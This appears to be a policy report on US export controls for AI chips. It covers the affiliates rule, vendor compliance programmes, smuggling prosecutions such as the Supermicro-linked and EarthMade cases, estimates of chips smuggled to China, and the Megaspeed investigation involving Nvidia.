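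The rule measures ownership rather than control, so a listed company that owns 49 per cent of a customer and can choose its directors would not trigger it. BIS does treat a significant minority stake as a red flag. A seller that knows a listed company owns part of its customer but cannot determine how much must obtain a licence, unless an exception applies. This reverses the usual position, in which a seller can rely on what the customer tells it.

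The 50% rule adds less for accelerators than for most other goods because the headquarters rule already covers subsidiaries with a Chinese ultimate parent. The 50% rule would still restrict a Malaysian data centre company in which two listed Chinese companies own 25 per cent each and a Malaysian family owns the rest, even though such a company might have no Chinese parent. The 50% rule would also cover chips below the performance limits in 3A090, to which the headquarters rule does not apply.

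BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after publishing it, under a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that the suspension covers affiliates of listed companies from every country, not just China. In the Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by 245. That is a small number for a rule that could affect thousands of subsidiaries, perhaps because BIS expected most sellers to drop a restricted customer rather than apply for a licence.

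The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days earlier, prolongs it through 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. As of early December, vendors therefore do not know which rule will apply to an order they accept now and deliver in February. Those that check for 50 per cent ownership anyway will be ready for either outcome. Checking also matters during the suspension, because selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company would probably still break the law.

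### What vendors say about their compliance programmes

The EAR do not generally require a vendor to have a compliance department or a head of compliance. American banks, by contrast, must have a programme against money laundering, appoint an officer to run it and have it independently tested. In November 2026 Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank, its regulator would already be on the premises and many executives would have lost their jobs, according to *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026). He may be right, but BIS has no equivalent of these banking rules for chip vendors.

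In May 2026, Nvidia told shareholders that it had no chief compliance officer. Senior executives, including the general counsel and the head of operations, managed the risks in their own areas, and the board's nominations and governance committee oversaw trade compliance. On 17 November, Nvidia announced a separate National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, which has three directors, meets at least once a quarter and will hire outside experts. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and another member, Stephen Neal, also chairs the nominations and governance committee.

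Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had also created the posts of Chief Compliance Officer and Vice President of Global Intelligence to help lead its existing export control team, which checks potential sales and looks for red flags (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that the Chief Security Officer would report directly to him.

He did not say to whom the new compliance officer would report, and news accounts differ. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, adds that Nvidia first intended the role to answer to a board committee. Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* (2026) describes an officer who reports to the board. Both could be partly right, since Nvidia announced on 17 November that its compliance teams would report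 to the new committee and, on daily operations, to the chief executive. The reporting line matters if the officer wants to block a large sale that the chief executive supports. A committee that meets four times a year cannot examine individual orders, but it can protect an officer who refuses one if the officer can go to it without the chief executive's permission.

Huang also told the senators he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. Even if he is right, that does not settle whether Nvidia complied with the EAR. A seller that does not believe a diversion is taking place still has knowledge in the legal sense if it is aware of a high probability of diversion or avoids finding out.

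Supermicro already had a vice president for trade and sanctions compliance when prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two others. The day after the indictment became public, the company made her acting chief compliance officer. Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, said it had a "robust compliance program" and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. If the allegations are true, Supermicro's staff did carry out audits and ask questions, but senior colleagues worked to defeat those efforts, a problem that a better checklist would not have solved.

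Dell has said that it requires distributors and resellers to follow export rules and that it may end its relationship with those that don't. For years, AMD has warned investors in its annual reports that some of its products end up on the "grey market", outside authorised sales channels. The warning is mostly about prices and sales, but it shows that AMD knew it did not fully control its distributors.

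Cerebras, a much smaller American chip designer, builds complete computers around its own very large chips and sells many of them directly, so it can deal with the end user itself. But its 2024 prospectus disclosed that a single customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi, had provided 87 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year, and that Cerebras needed US licences to deliver systems to the Emirates. A company in this position can learn a great deal about its buyer, but would find it extremely hard to turn that buyer away.

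These statements are hard to compare because they describe policies and posts rather than results. None of them gives the number of orders the company refused, sites it inspected or servers it could not find.

### Can vendors see past the first buyer?

Vendors know more about the next buyer of their products than they often suggest. They argue that they lose sight of a product once they have sold it to a distributor or server maker. Huang made a milder version of this argument when he told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex. He is probably right about chips that pass through several resellers.

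Nvidia's annual reports show that it has some information about where its chips go beyond its direct customers. In its report for the year that ended in January 2024, it estimated that one customer that bought mainly through server makers and distributors accounted for about 19 per cent of its revenue. It has said that it bases such estimates on sources including purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. A year later, it reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore had accounted for 18 per cent of revenue, while less than 2 per cent came from goods shipped there. Nvidia could not have made that comparison without knowing where its direct customers had their goods sent. These figures are estimates and totals, and Nvidia may know much less about a small reseller than about a giant cloud company, but a distributor's order for thousands of scarce accelerators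 is more like a cloud company's purchase than a small reseller's.

A vendor can also learn about its buyers from repairs. Accelerators fail fairly often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and faulty chip memory caused another 72. At that rate, the Japanese operator's 1,000 chips would have about 90 such faults a year. Many would need only a restart, but some would lead to a warranty claim, and the vendor can match the serial number on the claim with the original sale. Server makers handle more of these claims than chip designers do, because customers usually contact them first. Dell, for example, gives every server a service tag and asks customers to tell it when a machine changes owner or location.

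Vendors can also learn something from a lack of repair requests. An operator that has 1,000 accelerators and requests no repairs in a year may have its own engineers and spare parts, or it may no longer have the accelerators. Nvidia told CRN that it provides no service or support for systems diverted to China. This policy makes smuggled chips less attractive, but it also gives smugglers a reason not to contact the company.

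Software records are less complete. Some of Nvidia's accelerators come with a software subscription that the customer activates with the chip's serial number. This can link a chip to a user Nvidia never dealt with. But anyone can download the basic drivers without registering, so a smuggled accelerator can work for years without appearing in these records. Nvidia's newer Fleet Intelligence software is meant to help detect smuggling. These records are all unlikely to identify remote users, who deal only with the data centre's operator.

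The EAR already require vendors to use some of this information. BIS treats a request to repair or upgrade an accelerator as a red flag if there is reason to doubt that the owner had the necessary licence, and the vendor must resolve that red flag before doing the work. A support engineer's knowledge can count as the company's, just as a salesman's can, and BIS considers that failing to pass such information to senior compliance staff may be self-blinding.

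BIS does not require a vendor to search its warranty database for patterns if nothing has raised suspicion. A company that compares its repair and sales records will find discrepancies, and must then investigate each one or risk having "knowledge" of a violation. A competitor that keeps the two databases separate avoids that work and much of the legal risk, unless someone can show that it separated them for that purpose.

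## How have restricted chips reached China despite the checks?

By 17 November 2026, federal prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The statement responded to press reports about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia had stopped supplying. It did not list the cases. Four of the cases described below would account for 11 of the defendants, if the count includes them.

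The figure covers everyone charged, whatever the outcome of their case. A charge is an accusation that prosecutors still have to prove. A guilty plea becomes a conviction without a trial once a judge accepts it, but it establishes the guilt of only the person who enters it.

### Servers ordered through a company in Southeast Asia

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they call a "fixer". According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, each faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud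 the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", order servers as if the company would use them itself. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its Taiwan site and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

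The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought, and prosecutors have not put a value on everything that reached China. They say at least $510 million worth of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for such shipments almost everywhere from 15 May, which could explain the rush. For the total, prosecutors claim only that "most" of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, in a passage of the indictment quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power.

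Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to roughly 80,000 chips. By the same ratio, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 2,000 servers with eight chips each. Running all 80,000 chips would take at least 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre. Prosecutors say Company-1 had no capacity to store or use that many servers. If so, a check of its sites and power supply could have exposed the scheme before the largest shipments left, even without proof of where the servers were going.

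Supermicro instead had documents naming Company-1 as the end user, which prosecutors say were false. When it carried out an audit in August 2025, the real servers were allegedly already gone, and the auditors saw replicas in a rented warehouse. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of these dummies. Surveillance cameras later filmed Sun and a broker preparing some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

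A serial number sticker is weak evidence that the server under it is real. A working server also stores its serial number electronically, so the auditors could have picked some boxes at random, plugged in the machines and compared the stored numbers with the stickers. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of ten would have about a one in a thousand chance of including no dummies. Keeping the servers in a warehouse was also a warning sign, because they had cost roughly $250,000 each and a cloud company earns nothing from servers in boxes.

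Even inspecting installed machines has limits. Epoch AI cites a news report about a broker, "William", whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia. Epoch still counts all 2,400 of his chips as diverted.

Government investigators, not the company's audit, appear to have uncovered the alleged scheme. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. The FBI investigated alongside BIS. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain what first raised suspicion.

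#### One plea and one denial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he admitted the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its controls. The indictment also alleges that Sun helped stage the dummies for the inspection in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer during it.

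Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). That would leave time for him to testify against the others, if the deal requires it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. Chang has not appeared in court. The plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed, but prosecutors still have to prove that Liaw knew about it and took part.

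Supermicro was not a defendant when the case became public, and it still wasn't one in October. There have since been reports of a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors can use to demand evidence but is not a charge. The company suspended Liaw and Chang, dismissed Sun and later cut ties with all three. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

That statement may well be true, but Liaw was a director at the time, and BIS could treat what he knew as the company's own knowledge. Prosecutors describe Supermicro's compliance team as a target of the deception, which helps the company's case. But Supermicro received the money from the sales, so the alleged scheme was not simply a theft from the company.

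Supermicro's history adds to the questions about its internal controls. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw resigned all his positions in 2018, after an internal investigation related to accounting problems. He returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, two months after the alleged scheme began. In October 2024 EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor because it could no longer rely on what management told it. A special committee later found no evidence of fraud and called EY's decision unsupported by the facts. None of this concerned exports, but EY was doubting management's word during the same period in which, prosecutors say, a senior executive was deceiving the compliance staff.

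### A case against vendors' own staff in Taiwan

Separately from the American cases, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, over servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors say 74 servers reached mainland China. Fifty went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

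According to the prosecutors' document, staff must visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end servers. The eight that went through Japan, where some defendants had set up a company, would not have triggered a visit on their own, but the larger shipments should have. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager was the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips, and that other defendants created fake websites and false information about the buyers. If so, the person responsible for applying the check helped to get round it, and a stricter rule about visits would have made little difference.

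Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrest of its two employees, who by then had been dismissed or had left. If that is accurate, this is one of the few public cases in which a vendor helped catch its own staff. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

### Resellers inside the United States

A smuggler can also buy from within the United States, where the vendor usually needs no export licence because the sale is domestic. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) sets out three counts against him, which Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) lists as conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and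 conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that EarthMade bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would receive them.

One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. BIS considers it a red flag when a freight company is listed as the final destination, and a shipping company that pays for the goods should cause at least as much concern. But those payments went to EarthMade, the reseller. The server maker saw an American customer with an American address, and could have discovered the Malaysian connection only by asking EarthMade who its customers were. The FBI uncovered the alleged scheme and thanked unnamed private-sector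 partners for their help.

An earlier case in Florida was far smaller. In November 2025, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States. Prosecutors alleged that they bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that did no property business. An order for hundreds of A100s from a company with that name would have been suspicious, but prosecutors said one of the four had supplied the chips through his own electronics company in Alabama, so the seller had no interest in checking the buyer. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s in this case, equal in processing speed to 126 H100s, compared with about 141,000 in the Supermicro-linked scheme.

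The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Epoch AI cites the plea deal as its source for 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

Chips may also have been routed through Thailand. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of seeking millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company to ship on to China. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any chips left the country, because conspiracy consists of the agreement and steps towards carrying it out. The alleged plan depended on the seller accepting Thailand as the real destination, and a false address there would have defeated the seller's check on where the chips were going. The charge of seeking chips doesn't establish whether the company was deceived.

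Court records give a distorted picture of vendors' checks, because orders that compliance officers refuse rarely lead to prosecutions. They do show how much depends on investigators once an order has passed those checks. A June 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, puts the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million in total, compared with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

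### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei obtained a large supply of advanced chips without smuggling finished accelerators. The company has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 TSMC has needed a licence to make chips for it. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted US officials. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

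TSMC's check on its customer failed, and an outside laboratory discovered the failure. The design files showed TSMC that Sophgo was ordering a large chip suitable for AI, but not who had designed it. Critics can point out that TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei and was better placed than anyone to notice a resemblance. In TSMC's defence, a foundry makes thousands of designs and promises its customers confidentiality, which discourages its engineers from comparing different customers' designs. TSMC was still under US investigation in June 2025, according to CNAS.

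This one failure may have given China as much computing power as years of smuggling. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research organisation, put the number of dies at more than two million, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put it at nearly three million. A 910B performs roughly 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,120, about a third of an H100's. Two million working 910Bs would match about 650,000 H100s. Huawei will have got less, because some dies are always faulty and each accelerator also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory.

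#### What a foundry now has to show

Since January 2025, any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, has been presumed to be a restricted accelerator. Unless the foundry can show otherwise, it needs a licence for the chip wherever an accelerator would need one.

A foundry can rely on a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorized". If the designer is authorized, the foundry must collect information about the company and report to BIS. Alternatively, the foundry can rely on confirmation that the finished chip contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. This must come from a packaging company that BIS has approved, or from the foundry itself if it packages the chip outside China and the other D:5 countries. From 2027, the limit rises for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

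If Sophgo had placed its order under this rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver the dies to China, even if it had believed everything Sophgo told it. As a Chinese company without BIS approval, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own design. The packaging company probably could not have given the confirmation either, because a 500-square-millimetre die can hold 45 billion transistors at about 90 million per square millimetre.

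The presumption would have stopped that order because it doesn't depend on the foundry recognising Huawei. It is weaker against a front company that is based in a friendly country and qualifies as an authorized designer. In that case the foundry must again judge who its customer really is, although BIS now receives reports that could reveal a new company ordering far more chips than it could plausibly sell.

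### How many chips have smugglers moved?

No one has a direct count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It based the estimate on reports by six news organisations and its own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave stock figures claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards.

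The CNAS model is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total and repeats this many times to show how the totals vary. It covers shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and cloud companies that buy large numbers from vendors and pass on a portion. Its main weakness is the evidence on volumes, because sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock and two of them may advertise the same servers. CNAS calls the stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

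Epoch AI extended the approach to the end of 2025 and measured the result in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its 8-bit processing speed. Its median is 660,000, and it is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had produced a lower estimate by building on the CNAS figures. Epoch AI puts the three side by side:

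| H100-equivalents smuggled (90 per cent range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

(The yearly medians don't add up to the totals because the distributions are lopsided, with a small chance of very high values.)

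Part of the increase in 2025 comes from newer chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, and it counts a B200 as about 2.3 H100s. Its count of physical chips for the two years is 466,000, which is lower than its total in H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI reached its figure using two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduce this total for allegations that may be false or overstated and increase it for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, allows for sales that bypass dealers, and gives a median of 700,000.

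Two cases make up 89 per cent of the total in the first method, with 141,000 H100-equivalents from the Supermicro-linked scheme and 111,000 from Megaspeed. Neither figure has been proved in court, and Epoch allows that no chips may have been diverted in the Megaspeed case. The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the estimate even more. Epoch's central assumption, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected. Its range in the main text is 10 to 80 per cent, although a note gives the upper end as 60. For the same detected cases, a detection rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

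The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch averages random draws from its two methods, which makes extreme results rarer, and the resulting lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limit of either method (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging reduces error when the errors are independent, but both methods use some of the same news reports, and Epoch modelled the dealers largely on CNAS's work. This overlap also makes the three studies' broad agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

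Customs records provide more independent evidence of smuggling. In September 2026 an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. One would expect smuggling to produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia but not in China, where selling these chips is legal. At the price per chip implied by Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case, the full $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

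However, two countries' trade figures rarely match even when everyone reports honestly. The countries may classify a machine differently, or disagree about the origin of goods that pass through a free-trade zone. The analysis also covers only one route and cannot show which chips were in the servers.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one server. This count is firmer evidence than a simulation, but it is useful only as a minimum because careful smugglers don't name the chips in the paperwork.

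ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at more than 460,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is higher, and its lower limit is more than half the legal figure. Smuggling was therefore probably substantial compared with legal imports, though the evidence doesn't show that it exceeded them. Neither figure includes what Huawei built from TSMC's dies, which the estimates of China's total computing power do include.

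### Chips in blacklisted universities

Chinese public institutions often publish their purchases, and some of these records name restricted chips. In October 2026 the management school of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known local company. The university does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the Entity List since 2001, and BIS has refused most licences to supply it since 2019.

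The university also rented computing power under five contracts in 2026. In January its cybersecurity school signed two of them, for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them through reinforcement learning. In April another institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan to use at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

Not all of these purchases are evidence of smuggling. A Chinese company could lawfully buy A100s until the autumn of 2022 and A800s until late 2023, so a supplier may be renting out old stock. The H200s in the January contracts are much harder to explain that way. BIS had only just opened case-by-case review, and by mid-July only a very small quantity had reached China under licence. The two chips bought in October could have come from a licensed delivery, but the January rule didn't lift the restrictions on listed universities, so somebody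 would still have broken the conditions.

Reuters, which found Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and institutes buying or renting restricted chips. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed such purchases in recent years, two of them within the previous few months.

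In contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Many of the chips were part of large orders covering several products and suppliers, so a search for chip purchases could easily miss them. The chips averaged about $30,000 each, so these buyers do not seem to have paid much extra to get around the controls.

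Fifty-six chips are a tiny fraction of any estimate of the number smuggled. The records are more useful for identifying the users, since they show that institutions specifically barred by the US government obtained the chips from ordinary Chinese suppliers. No vendor's check on its first buyer would catch these sales, because a chip may have changed hands several times before a university orders it, and the last seller is a Chinese company that American officials cannot easily inspect or punish.

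Vendors could still learn from the same public records that some of their partners supply restricted organisations. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of the more than 120 partners in China listed on Nvidia's website had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List, including a unit of the Chinese armed forces. Not every contract was shown to involve Nvidia products, and a partner may lawfully sell office furniture or Chinese-made servers to a listed university. But some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips, and journalists found them without access to Nvidia's sales data.

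## What happened at Megaspeed, and what was Nvidia's part?

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that puts Nvidia AI chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia and sells computing time on them. Its largest known customer was a subsidiary of Alibaba. US authorities are investigating whether some of its chips were sent on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the authorities had charged nobody by 7 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Official statements on the case are short, and most of the detail comes from journalists who have seen trade records, loan filings and Megaspeed's internal documents.

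### A small company with a very large customer

In November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the headquarters rule, a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, transferred Megaspeed to a newly registered Singaporean company. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. The New York Times reported this sequence, and Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, repeats it in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). He adds that Megaspeed had no customers at the time, had never run a data centre and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. That would have bought about 23 servers at the prices it later paid.

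Megaspeed has acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 accelerators, according to EconoTimes. Reuters reviewed internal documents in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion of contracts in 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives that total in Singapore dollars. The $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping agreements, so the EconoTimes figure is a better guide to what Megaspeed bought.

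Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes two entries from March 2025 for refundable deposits, one of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and the other of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. Four months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips at $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. The deposits roughly covered the price of comparable equipment, which would help explain how such a small company could buy so much.

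Some of Speedmatrix's largest recorded purchases were from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. BIS put Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, on the Entity List in 2023. McGuire points out that US vendors could still sell accelerators to Aivres without a licence, because the export controls do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

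### The investigation and Nvidia's "no sell" decision

Commerce and the Department of Justice gave the official account in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The departments did not say what the agents found. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

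Nvidia may have had an earlier warning. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, EconoTimes reports. He did not say which authority had asked.

Nvidia's representatives have given different reasons for the "no sell" decision. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that it followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where the company had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But around August 2026, Teter had reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Both reasons could have played a part, but the difference matters for compliance, because a customer that will not open its boxes may be hiding a diversion,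 while bad publicity is mainly a commercial problem.

Teter also reportedly said that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out, but Singapore's government has described her as a former chief executive, chairwoman and key controller of the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left on 30 August 2025.

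### Chips that arrived after the cut-off

Nvidia says it has banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, apart from spare parts that Commerce allowed it to send. But Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises the findings and notes that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner a year later.

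Nvidia's statement and the trade records can both be accurate if another company sold Megaspeed the chips, and the internal documents suggest that company was Aivres. They list the 249 modules that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025 under its dealings with Aivres. The price of each module fits a full rack of 72 chips, which would make the order 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November import records show 2 per cent fewer chips at almost exactly the same price per chip.

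The order also matches a $1.1 billion agreement with Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary. Megaspeed was to supply Apex with another 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by 28 February 2026. That equals the capacity of 249 GB300 racks, each of which can perform 180 petaflops, or 180,000 trillion operations per second, of dense 16-bit arithmetic. Reuters could not establish which of the recorded deals went ahead, and the match does not prove that the racks were for Apex. But the most likely explanation is that Megaspeed ordered them for Alibaba a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, and received most of them in November.

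If so, Nvidia's ban had a large gap. Nvidia had known since May 2025 that investigators were interested in indirect sales, and an order for 249 of its newest racks is big enough for a chip designer to ask its server maker who the racks are for. In December 2026, 17 months after the order, Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company.

Nvidia also had trouble counting the chips Megaspeed already owned. Bloomberg found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low, a gap equal to more than a third of Megaspeed's reported total. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia also told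 US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not comment on the discrepancy.

### Resignation and reinstatement

In November 2026, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, and Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia at first ruled out his return, but reinstated him 11 days later. Some US officials suspect that Alice Huang had links with Chinese intelligence. Reuters has been unable to verify this, and Beijing denies it.

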